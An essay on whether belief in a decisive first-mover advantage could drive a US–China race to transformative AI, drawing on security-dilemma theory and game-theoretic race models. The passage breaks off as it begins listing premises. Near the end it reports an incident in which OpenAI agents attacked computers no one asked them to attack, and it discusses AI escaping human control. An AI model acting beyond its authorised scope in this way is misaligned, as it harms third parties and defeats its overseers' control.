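# Belief in a decisive first-mover advantage and the AI security dilemma

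## The security dilemma and the prize for arriving first

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe, even if none wants to attack. Scholars of international relations have used the idea since 1950 to explain why states that would prefer peace end up in arms races. It now appears in debates about the United States, China and transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change economies and militaries on the scale of an industrial revolution. Some people believe that the first country to build such AI could disarm its rivals or outgrow them permanently, so even a government that doesn't want to dominate anyone may fear coming second. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the prospect of such an advantage could by itself set off an intense security dilemma.

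### How defensive states come to threaten each other

The political scientist John Herz named the dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He began with groups that live side by side with no authority above them, a condition theorists call anarchy. Each group has to worry that another will attack or dominate it, so it gathers power for protection. This makes its neighbours less secure, so they gather power too. Since nobody ever feels entirely safe, Herz saw no natural point at which the process would stop.

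Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained why states find it so hard to protect themselves without threatening others. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbours, but states seldom have an equivalent. Britain before the First World War needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy that strong could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. When Germany built a large fleet, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, warned that it could open the way to the conquest of Britain. He saw no matching danger to Germany from British ships, but the Germans did, because their colonies and overseas trade were vulnerable to those ships.

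A spiral follows when each state sees the other's defensive response as a threat and answers in kind. Jervis traced spirals to a failure of empathy. Leaders who know their own intentions are peaceful assume that the rival knows it too, so they take the rival's objections as evidence of bad intent. In the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation claiming to be the treaty's target should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no one pursues them. By that reasoning, Soviet objections would be a sign of aggressive intent even if they came from fear.

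### When the dilemma is severe

Jervis used two variables to explain why arms races occur only some of the time, even though anarchy is constant. The first is whether attack is easier than defence, meaning that a state can destroy the other's army and take its land more easily than it can hold its own. The second is whether states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A line of forts cannot occupy a neighbour's territory, so a state that builds little else poses little threat. A state can use tanks, however, either to resist an invasion or to lead one. Combining the two variables gives four predictions.

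| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **Preparations look alike** | Doubly dangerous. States that want only safety buy the same weapons as aggressors and have reason to strike first. Europe before 1914 comes close. | A milder dilemma. States still alarm each other, but each can be fairly secure with roughly equal forces. Most of history looks like this. |
| **Preparations look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression remains possible. Peaceful states can signal their intentions and get warning of an attack. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states need no offensive forces, and an aggressor reveals itself by buying them. |

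No state can shield its cities from nuclear weapons, but a state with a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing any attack, can make attacking it suicidal. Jervis therefore treated mutual deterrence as the equivalent of strong defence. Both sides can have it at once, and he estimated that deterring a direct attack cost the United States less than one per cent of national output. A missile shield over cities, normally considered defensive, becomes an offensive system because a state that no longer fears retaliation is free to threaten others.

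AI probably belongs in the upper row of the table. In a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI's civilian and military uses are deeply integrated and often functionally identical. To tell them apart, an inspector would need access to a country's military and commercial secrets. The column is harder to determine because some analysts expect AI to help attackers, for instance by making new biological weapons easier to invent, while others think defenders will find workable countermeasures.

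### Three advantages that come apart

People who talk about "winning" an AI race tend to conflate a first-mover advantage, the gain from developing a technology before rivals do, with a first-strike advantage, the gain from attacking before being attacked. They often also assume that attack is easier than defence. Any of these can hold without the others.

The atomic bomb shows that a state can be the first to build a weapon without gaining much from striking first. The United States was the only country with the bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union soon built its own. By the time Jervis wrote, both countries had forces that could survive an attack, and he saw no incentive for either to strike first in a crisis.

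A first-strike advantage can exist without a lead in development. Suppose two countries field the same land-based missiles on the same day, and each missile carries several warheads with separate targets. One missile can now destroy several of the enemy's on the ground, so whoever fires first gains a great deal, even though neither side developed the weapon first and neither could hold enemy territory with it. Jervis worried that relying on these missiles would recreate the pressures of vulnerable bomber fleets.

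Attack can also be easier than defence without giving an advantage to the side that moves first. Jervis imagined a state that could easily send guerrillas abroad, where destroying each one would take ten defenders. But sending them first would do little to stop a rival from sending its own, so neither side would need to rush.

The advantages can still reinforce one another. A state that expects to lose a development race may consider a preventive attack, which is a strike or sabotage meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Its motive would be the rival's growing lead, even if existing weapons gave no general advantage to striking first.

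### What would make the prize decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined it as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable [its holder] to achieve complete world domination", as quoted in Mateusz's critique of AI racing, written at the research group Convergence Analysis. In practice the term covers any lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, and such a lead could take two forms.

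One form of decisive advantage is disarmament. AI might help a state find an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that stops every missile. The adversary would lose its means of retaliation, and with it most of its ability to refuse demands. The other form is permanent outgrowth, which needs no attack. AI systems that improve AI could bring about an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in capability driven by the systems' own research. Rendall and colleagues cite William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if AI keeps scaling without a collective decision to slow down. A country that entered such a period well before its rivals might pull so far ahead that they could never again contest its choices. The lead must be permanent to be decisive, so a first-mover advantage that a rival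 erases in two years would not count, even if it was profitable.

Mateusz objects that even enormous superiority often fails to give control. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but did not get the political outcomes it wanted. The people of North Sentinel Island, who number at most a few hundred and have stone-age tools, have driven off every attempt at contact, though Mateusz acknowledges that outsiders have had little to gain there. These cases are better evidence of how hard it is to govern people than of how hard it is to disarm them. More importantly, a state that does not expect world domination would still have enough reason to race if it feared that a rival could neutralize its nuclear deterrent or dictate terms in one vital dispute.

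### Two states that want only safety

Suppose two states, A and B, don't want to conquer anyone, and each would most like both to develop AI slowly and carefully. A's planners first consider the case where B is racing. If A holds back, B arrives first and A's independence depends on B's goodwill. If A races too, it may arrive first or at least close behind, so in this case A should race.

The planners then suppose that B is holding back. A would now prefer to hold back as well. This makes the situation a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers caution if the other is cautious and races only if it expects the other to race. But A has to choose without knowing whether B is holding back. Jervis illustrated the point with Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters eat well if all of them stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a rabbit. A hunter who will starve if he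 misses a meal is likely to go after the rabbit, even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. When misplaced trust would mean losing sovereignty, a small doubt about B can outweigh a strong preference for restraint.

B's planners reason the same way, and they know that A's planners do too. If A prepares in case B is racing, B sees the preparations and its own doubt about A grows.

States usually have ways to keep such doubts manageable. A resilient state can wait to see what its rival does and then respond. Opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb argued that the American margin of safety could absorb a Soviet lead. The programme's advocates replied, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." In the AI debate, belief in a decisive prize likewise rules out waiting, because it implies that a state would have no time to respond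 once its rival had arrived first.

States can also build trust by dividing a large bargain into many small ones, so that a single betrayal does little harm and the victim can retaliate next time. This fails when one betrayal could be decisive. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) compares the problem to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, repetition can't make cooperation safe, because the one who is betrayed may not survive to retaliate.

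A state that wants safety might also decide that dominance is the safest position. It would then race whatever the other side did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing even though both prefer mutual caution to a race. In formal models of the race, whether this happens depends on the size of the prize. Dominance would not reassure other states because, as Jervis noted, a state that makes itself invulnerable by outmatching its neighbours can also exploit them.

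This reasoning can go wrong by leaving out an option. A 1903 British army memorandum on a railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, compared the outcomes if only Britain built a line, if only Russia did, and if both did. It favoured building, but omitted the case in which neither built. Mateusz finds a similar step among advocates of an AI race, who commonly claim that China would race whatever the United States did. That may be true, but it needs evidence, because it rules out the possibility that neither country races, on which the case for restraint depends.

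### Why peaceful promises may not reassure

Two states sometimes cannot make a deal even when both would prefer one. Fearon explains this as a commitment problem, in which a state may be unable to bind itself to an agreement that it will later have reason to break. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows the logic with a simple bargain. Two states divide a territory worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p* and B wins it with probability 1 − *p*, and the fighting destroys a fraction *d* of its value. War is therefore worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B. These sum to 1 − *d*, which is less than 1, so some peaceful division always leaves both better off.

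A hypothetical example shows how a shift in power can spoil that division. Suppose the territory is worth 1 a year for ten years, each side has an even chance of winning a war, and war would destroy a fifth of the territory's value. Each side then expects 0.4 a year from fighting, less than the 0.5 it would get from an equal split. Now suppose that A's AI programme will raise its chance of victory to 95 per cent next year. A could then expect 0.76 a year from fighting, so it would leave B at most 0.24. Even if A gave B the whole territory for the first year, B would get at most 1 + (9 × 0.24), or 3.16, over the decade. B would therefore do better to fight immediately, which gives it an expected 4. A lasting equal split would give each side 5, but nobody can hold A to it.

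Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power can make states fight even when a better deal exists, and that this mechanism is behind preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and fights over assets that affect future bargaining power. A decisive lead in AI would be an extreme shift of this kind.

The weaker side's response depends on how destructive war would be. If fighting would destroy nine-tenths of the value, an immediate war is worth only 0.5 to B over the decade. B would do slightly better by keeping its half for one year and accepting whatever A left it afterwards. Between nuclear powers, the commitment problem may therefore lead to fewer attacks than we would expect from the first set of numbers. It would still give B a strong reason to race, since racing is the other way to prevent the shift.

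Even a sincere promise from A reassures B less than one might expect. In most accounts of the spiral, states mistrust each other because they cannot see each other's motives or because those motives may change. In Fearon's argument, states understand each other perfectly and never change their minds, yet a state that grows stronger still has reason to ask for more. This applies most clearly where the two sides already disagree about something, as the United States and China do over Taiwan. If A wanted only safety, now and always, B would have less to fear. But B still could not relax because, as Jervis points out, leaders cannot bind their successors, and a new government that inherited A's dominant position could break the promise.

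Advanced AI might itself ease the problem. Rendall and colleagues mention the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most cognitive work at least as well as people, could enable countries to make binding commitments. But B needs such a commitment before A pulls ahead, and the technology that could make it binding may arrive together with A's lead.

### Real and perceived advantage

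B's decision in each of these examples depends on what its leaders expect A's AI to do. Jervis stressed that decision makers act on how vulnerable they feel, which can differ from how vulnerable they are. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, applies the point to AGI, arguing that even if a disarming first strike were a technical fantasy, the fear that a rival was close to one could motivate a preventive attack. A false belief that arriving first brings a decisive prize can therefore drive a race, just as false beliefs about the power of attack added to the pressure for war in 1914.

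Peace can also last for a while because leaders don't realize how much they could gain by striking first. Jervis thought that the 1950s, when the superpowers relied on vulnerable weapons, would have been more dangerous had leaders understood this advantage. With AI, leaders could easily overestimate or underestimate the advantage of moving first. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are often very inaccurate. Washington and Beijing could assess the same systems and disagree about who is ahead, by how much, and whether the lead would matter in a war.

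## How the size of the prize changes the incentive to race

A country that would prefer to be careful may still race against an equally careful rival if the gain from arriving first rather than second is large enough. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) calculate how large that gain must be. Their model reduces the contest between the United States and China to a single choice faced by two identical countries. It leaves out a great deal, but it shows how believing in a decisive prize affects the decision.

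### A race described by four numbers

Each country chooses between developing AGI cautiously and racing, which means going faster by giving less priority to reducing risk. They choose once, without seeing each other's choice, and exactly one of them will develop AGI first. Four quantities determine what each can expect:

- *A* is the value of arriving first, including the gains from putting AGI to use. (*A* and *B* are values here, no longer the names of states.)
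- *B* is the value of arriving second and adopting the technology once the other country has it.
- *x* is the chance that a cautious country arrives first when its rival races. It is below one half. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance.
- *c* is the cost that each country bears if either of them races. It covers loss of control over AI, misuse of AI to make weapons, and conflict between great powers.

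The difference *A* − *B* is the prize gap. The table gives each country's expected payoff, first as a formula and then for two sets of illustrative numbers that do not come from RAND. Both sets use *A* = 100, *x* = 0.3 and *c* = 10, and differ only in the value of arriving second.

| What happens | Expected payoff | *B* = 20 | *B* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | 60 | 80 |
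| This country races alone | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 66 | 78 |
| This country is cautious alone | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* | 34 | 62 |
| Both race | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* | 50 | 70 |

Suppose first that arriving second is worth 20. If the rival is cautious, a country gets 66 by racing and 60 by holding back. If the rival races, it gets 50 by racing and 34 by holding back. Both countries should therefore race whatever the other does, which leaves each with 50 when it could have had 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing creates no extra value in the model, because one country always gets *A* and the other always gets *B*. Together the countries expect 120 if both are cautious and 100 otherwise. A country that races alone raises its own expected payoff by 6 and lowers its rival's by 26.

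The threshold comes from comparing what racing adds with what it costs. Racing against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of arriving first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. The improvement is 0.5 − *x*, and arriving first instead of second is worth *A* − *B*, so the better odds are worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). In the example that is 0.2 × 80, or 16. The country also brings the shared cost on itself, so racing pays if

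(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If the rival is already racing, the shared cost *c* will arise whether or not the country races too. Staying cautious only lowers the country's chance of arriving first from 0.5 to *x*, so racing is worth 16 more than caution, however large *c* is.

Now suppose that arriving second is worth 60. The better odds from racing are then worth only 0.2 × 40, or 8, which is less than the shared loss of 10. If its rival is cautious, a country gets 80 by holding back and 78 by racing, so it does better by holding back. If its rival races, it gets 62 by holding back and 70 by racing, so it does better by racing too. The game is now a trust dilemma with two equilibria, mutual caution and mutual racing, meaning that neither country can improve on either outcome by changing its own choice alone. In this example, halving the prize gap makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee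 it.

The threshold depends on the prize gap, not on how valuable AGI is overall. Adding 1,000 to both *A* and *B* would leave every decision unchanged. Abraham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could be worth as much as $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year worldwide, but deciding whether to race requires an estimate of how much of that value the second country would miss.

A decisive strategic advantage would matter mainly because it would lower *B*. Abraham and colleagues assume that *B* is positive, which fits a country that adopts AGI late better than one that loses its independence, but the threshold also holds when *B* is negative. If *B* were −100, the gap would be 200 and the better odds would be worth 40, so only a shared loss above 40 would remove the temptation to race. A secure second strike or an ability to catch up quickly would raise *B*.

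### How much trust caution requires

RAND's payoffs imply exactly how confident a country must be of its rival's caution before it holds back, although Abraham and colleagues do not derive the figure. Let *t* be the probability that the rival holds back. With *B* = 60, caution earns 2 more than racing if the rival is cautious and 8 less if the rival races. Caution is therefore the better choice only if 2*t* exceeds 8(1 − *t*), which requires *t* to be above 80 per cent. In general, a country should hold back only if

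*t* > (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) / *c*.

A country that thought its rival equally likely to race or hold back would expect 74 from racing and 71 from caution, so it would race, even though it would prefer above all that both be cautious. The next table shows how the required confidence changes with the value of arriving second, with the other numbers unchanged.

| Value of arriving second | Prize gap | Value of better odds | Confidence needed |
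|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 16 | No level is enough |
| 60 | 40 | 8 | 80% |
| 80 | 20 | 4 | 40% |
| 90 | 10 | 2 | 20% |

In this example, the formula reaches 100 per cent at a prize gap of 50, where the prisoner's dilemma begins. Below that gap, a government could think the prize too small to justify racing against a cautious rival, yet still race because it was only 70 per cent sure the rival would be cautious. Inspections could help by raising its confidence. Above that gap, even certainty that the rival would be cautious would not stop a country from racing in a game played only once.

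The confidence needed also depends on the shared cost and on *x*. Doubling the shared cost from 10 to 20 halves it. Raising *x* from 0.3 to 0.4 also halves it, which would happen if cutting corners did less to speed up development.

Lowering the shared cost can leave both countries worse off. Suppose *B* is 60 and researchers find a way to make racing safer, so that *c* falls from 10 to 7. The better odds are worth 8, which is now more than *c*, so racing is now the better choice whatever the rival does. Two countries that trusted each other would have had 80 each before the discovery, but afterwards they race and get 73 each. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, finds a similar effect in a model of when states deploy a technology before learning how to minimise its risks. If competitors have been avoiding the most dangerous technologies, making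 those technologies safer may tempt competitors to use them, which can cancel or even reverse the benefit.

### Whether a second racer adds to the danger

Mutual racing is so hard to escape in the RAND model partly because two racers are no more dangerous than one. A country that holds back while its rival races loses ground without making anyone safer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a harsher version of this result using a real options model, which values the freedom to wait before investing. If the second mover faces the same probability of ruin whatever it does, waiting does not make it safer, so competitors deploy as fast as possible even when they expect to lose by doing so.

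Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their result could change if a second racer raised the risk. In the example with *B* = 60, suppose the shared harm is 10 with one racer and 20 with two. If both countries raced, each would then get 60, less than the 62 that a cautious country gets against a racer. Caution would be the better choice whatever the rival did, so neither country would need to trust the other. The case for racing against a racer therefore depends on the empirical claim that a second reckless programme would add little to the danger. It might add a lot if each programme had its own chance of losing control of a system, but very little if the first was already almost certain to end in disaster.

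*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) builds this possibility into a model of a moratorium on superintelligence. The chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent if the winning country raced and zero if it paused. Pausing therefore has some value even against a country that races, because the one that paused might still win. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, so the winner's advantage, *W*, is the same as the prize gap.

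For two equally capable countries with little uncertainty about the technology, the paper's formulas give two thresholds for the harm from losing control, measured as a multiple of the value of a safe win. When the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), both countries race if the harm is below about 1.6 times that value, and each pauses whatever the other does if it is above 8.9 times. Between the thresholds, they face a trust dilemma. If *W* falls to 0.7, the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. A smaller prize therefore makes a pause easier to sustain here too, but a wide range remains in which each side must trust the other.

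Roussel and colleagues assume that a pause is completely safe and that if both countries pause, one of them still ends up with safe superintelligence. These assumptions describe very careful development better than they describe a ban that leaves everyone without the technology for years. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it can be built safely.

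### When the countries can respond to each other

Governments would adjust their pace over time, so Abraham and colleagues extend the game over many rounds. In each round, AGI does not arrive with probability *p*. If it does arrive, the game ends with the payoffs already described. Until then, each country earns an interim return from less advanced AI, which is *M* when both are cautious and *L* for a country that races alone.

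Suppose first that each country must keep the same pace until AGI arrives. Mutual caution is then stable if

((1 − *p*) / *p*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *M* − *L*.

The term in brackets is the temptation from the original game, and the fraction in front of it shrinks as AGI becomes more distant. With *B* = 20, the temptation is 6. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, caution must earn about 0.67 more per round than racing alone to offset that temptation. If the chance is 50 per cent, caution must earn 6 more per round.

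Interim returns can also give a country a reason to race. With *B* = 60, the final prize alone gives it no reason to race against a cautious rival, but at a 10 per cent chance of arrival, earning just 0.25 more per round as the lone racer would be enough. Ordinary commercial or military gains could therefore drive a race even if neither country thought that AGI would bring a decisive advantage.

The prospects for restraint improve if countries can react. Abraham and colleagues consider a "grim trigger" strategy, in which both countries are cautious until one of them races, after which both race permanently. To see how it works, suppose that interim returns are the same whatever the countries do. Their condition for cooperation then simplifies to

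*c* > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

A country that cheats improves its odds only if AGI arrives in the one round before its rival reacts. It suffers the shared loss whenever AGI arrives, because both countries race once the rival has reacted. In the *B* = 20 example, cooperation can last if the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below 62.5 per cent. Both countries can therefore stay cautious in a repeated game, even with payoffs that would lead them to race in a single game. At a 10 per cent chance per round, cheating would be worthwhile only if the prize gap exceeded 500.

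As with Fearon's gunslingers, the threat of punishment works only if there is a next round. A round in effect lasts as long as it takes to discover cheating and respond, so slow detection raises the chance that AGI arrives before the cheater can be punished. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress that punishment requires a way to detect that a rival has stopped cooperating.

The paper also assumes that the probability of AGI arriving stays constant, although it notes that this probability might rise as research accumulates. If it did, cooperation would become harder as AGI approached. Countries that expected an agreement to collapse near the end would have less to lose by breaking it early. The extended model therefore supports an early agreement that detects violations quickly more than a plan to slow down at the last moment.

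### How enmity and information affect safety

In the RAND model a country either races or doesn't, whereas in an older model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), competitors choose how much safety to give up. Each of several teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*. Each team picks a safety level between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which works as intended with a probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

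A team's payoff is 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds. The quantity *e*, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, therefore represents the prize gap. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The table shows the chance of disaster for two teams, calculated from their formulas.

| What the teams know | *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 |
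|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 42% |

Halving enmity lowers the risk in every row. Risk also falls when capability matters more relative to cutting corners, as the last column shows. Less intuitively, risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about any team's capabilities, including their own. A team that knows it has a close rival will cut corners to stay ahead, but without any information about capabilities, it cannot tell whether taking a risk would change who wins.

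Openness would therefore be risky if this result held generally, but the result assumes that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, allow for luck. They use "decisiveness" to mean how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning, whereas a decisive strategic advantage concerns what the winner gets. A race for a minor weapon could be far more decisive in their sense than a race for world domination, which could be close to a lottery. In RAND's terms, greater decisiveness means a lower *x*.

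Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. They also find that when states learn about each other's capabilities, those that are far apart compete less, while those that are close cut back sharply on safety. Public knowledge of capabilities is therefore more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high, because a small advantage in performance then almost guarantees victory. When progress depends more on luck, public knowledge is safer.

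The space race is one example of a close contest becoming public. President Eisenhower had given little priority to launching an American satellite quickly until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States then hurried and reached orbit less than four months later.

Their account of the atomic bomb illustrates rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more certain that a bomb could be built, and the United States spent heavily on it. The case fits the model but doesn't test it, because America's entry into the war could explain much of this change on its own.

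Enmity in this model can come from an existing rivalry between states or from a technology so powerful that losing would hurt even against a milder opponent. Emery-Xu and colleagues presume that the United States would have accepted less risk in building the bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. Belief in a decisive prize adds the fear of losing to any existing rivalry. But a smaller prize would not guarantee safety, because Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a highly decisive race can become extremely dangerous even when enmity is low.

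### Leaders, laggards and companies

The countries in the RAND model start out equal. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe study what a country does when it is behind, which also depends on how hostile the rivals are. If they are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard refrains from using a risky technology unless it catches up. If they are highly hostile and the laggard is close to the leader, it cuts corners in the hope of getting ahead. In that case, letting the laggard catch up reduces the shared risk.

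A bigger lead may not let the leader slow down safely. A lead large enough to make the laggard give up might calm the race, but a smaller one could provoke the laggard to gamble. Roussel and colleagues find a related outcome in which the leading country pauses because it is likely to win anyway and fears a catastrophe, while the laggard takes the opportunity to race.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two reasons why AI companies might go faster than a common rule would allow. Each company wants to arrive before the others, and each bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. In an illustrative scenario, three racing companies take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months.

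If racing at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, removing the contest for the prize first closes more than 90 per cent of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. If the chance is 25 per cent, it closes 69 per cent. These shares depend on which force is removed first, and averaging over both orders lowers them to 65 and 44 per cent. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that the companies would choose the racing speed he had assumed, so in his model the contest accounts for whatever speed the other forces could not explain. His results show that the prize could be the main cause of excessive speed, but they do not measure its influence on real companies, let alone governments.

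### The assumption that both countries see the same game

The two countries in RAND's model have identical payoffs, but those of the United States and China may differ. Abraham and colleagues point to evidence that the United States is concentrating on building the most advanced models while China may be more interested in spreading AI through its economy. A country that expected to do well as a fast follower would put a higher value on arriving second, but that would not be enough to keep it out of a race. If China had the payoffs for *B* = 60 and the United States had those for *B* = 20, the United States would race whatever China did. China would then race too, because it would get 70 from racing and 62 from caution. Mutual caution in a single game requires both countries to be below the threshold.

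Their model also assumes that the two countries have the same information and the same estimates of all four numbers. This is a strong assumption, since nobody has built AGI and each government guards what it knows. If their beliefs differed, the countries could make different choices. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation becomes viable if Washington and Beijing come to agree that the danger exceeds the advantage of building AGI first. Their model cannot show how the two governments would reach that agreement, or what either should do if it were the only one to hold that view.

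Several of their other simplifying assumptions bear on the size of the prize: one country is certain to develop AGI, there is no third competitor, governments control the pace (although companies do most of the work), and the shared cost is independent of the prize. But AI powerful enough to disarm a rival might also be harder to control. If *c* rose with *A*, the most valuable prize would not necessarily produce the strongest incentive to race. With *B* at 20, for example, doubling *A* to 200 raises the value of better odds from 16 to 36. If the same leap in capability raised the shared cost from 10 to 40, two countries that had been in a prisoner's dilemma would be in a trust dilemma.

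## The case that the first state could dominate and must not be the rival

People who want the United States to win the race would value coming second far below any figure used so far. They expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, to let whoever builds it first dominate everyone else. They also think Chinese dominance would be so bad that the United States cannot risk coming second.

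### How a head start could become dominance

When Bostrom introduced the idea of a decisive strategic advantage in 2014, he argued that whether the leading project could gain one depends on how its lead over the runner-up compares with the time it takes to get from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. With a six-month lead and a ten-year transition, the two projects have similar systems throughout, and neither can easily dominate. If the transition takes three months, the leader finishes it before the runner-up has started.

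Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied this reasoning to the United States and China in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers making a century of military progress in less than a decade. His main historical evidence is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. But the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. It won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI improved very rapidly.

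The Gulf War shows how lopsided a battle between two generations of technology can be, but it is weaker evidence that one country could dominate the world. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years. The coalition had also already deployed its better weapons when the fighting began, whereas a country with superintelligence would have to design, build and deploy its new weapons before its rival caught up. Aschenbrenner believes that such a country could even destroy a rival's nuclear forces without suffering significant casualties, which is the most disputed part of his case.

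He did not think the United States could count on arriving first. In 2024 he considered American companies well ahead, but he expected China to outbuild them and steal their algorithms. China had added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. He also thought security at American AI companies was so poor that Chinese spies could steal a finished model, which China could then use to start its own intelligence explosion.

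Aschenbrenner particularly fears a Chinese victory because a dictatorship might then become permanent and impose its will abroad. Dictatorships have so far been vulnerable to coups and uprisings, but robotic soldiers and police that obeyed one leader perfectly would remove both dangers. He admits that he doesn't know what the Chinese Communist Party intends and that it might leave other countries alone, but he cites its treatment of the Uyghurs and Hong Kong as reasons not to take the chance.

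### A lead that pays for caution

Aschenbrenner wants a large lead partly so that the United States would have time to slow down. He thinks developers might have to stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make sure they can control their systems. A country could do that with a two-year lead but would probably keep going if it were only two months ahead. He has little faith in a treaty, because either side could break it and reach a decisive advantage too quickly for the other to respond.

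Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, puts more weight on slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that AI has advanced much faster since the summer because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. He was also alarmed when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. He wants companies to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. He also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones. He believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and that companies could gain this time without giving up the American lead.

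Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?* that Amodei also thinks democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more than that, those projects could pull ahead. Amodei expects the projects to take risks with AI that might escape human control. Even if they avoided disaster, he writes, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

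Amodei therefore asks for both a lead and a slower pace, which are compatible if companies use the lead as time for safety work. If American companies were nine months ahead, they could spend up to nine months on safety, and delaying China by another three months would give them three more. That is why, in an essay about slowing down, he also asks Washington to withhold advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, Amodei also wants to stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones without permission, and he urges democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible".

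In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei explained why he thinks caution depends on a lead. He said both sides would have rational economic and military reasons to keep going unless they saw very strong evidence of danger, and he accepted the argument that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down alone.

The plan is weak because the measures meant to buy time for safety give China a reason to hurry. An opinion article in the New Indian Express, *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (2026), compares Amodei's proposal to the outcome in Roussel and colleagues' model where the leader pauses and the laggard races. In that model, the article points out, greater fear of a catastrophe stops the laggard from racing, but a shortage of chips does not. Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing information about AI incidents with Beijing. Chip controls might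 still make a pause safer for the United States by slowing China down, but they would do little to persuade China to join it.

### What the argument needs

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the case for racing before arguing against it. They identify four premises:

1. It is technically feasible to build AGI, or some other very powerful AI, soon.
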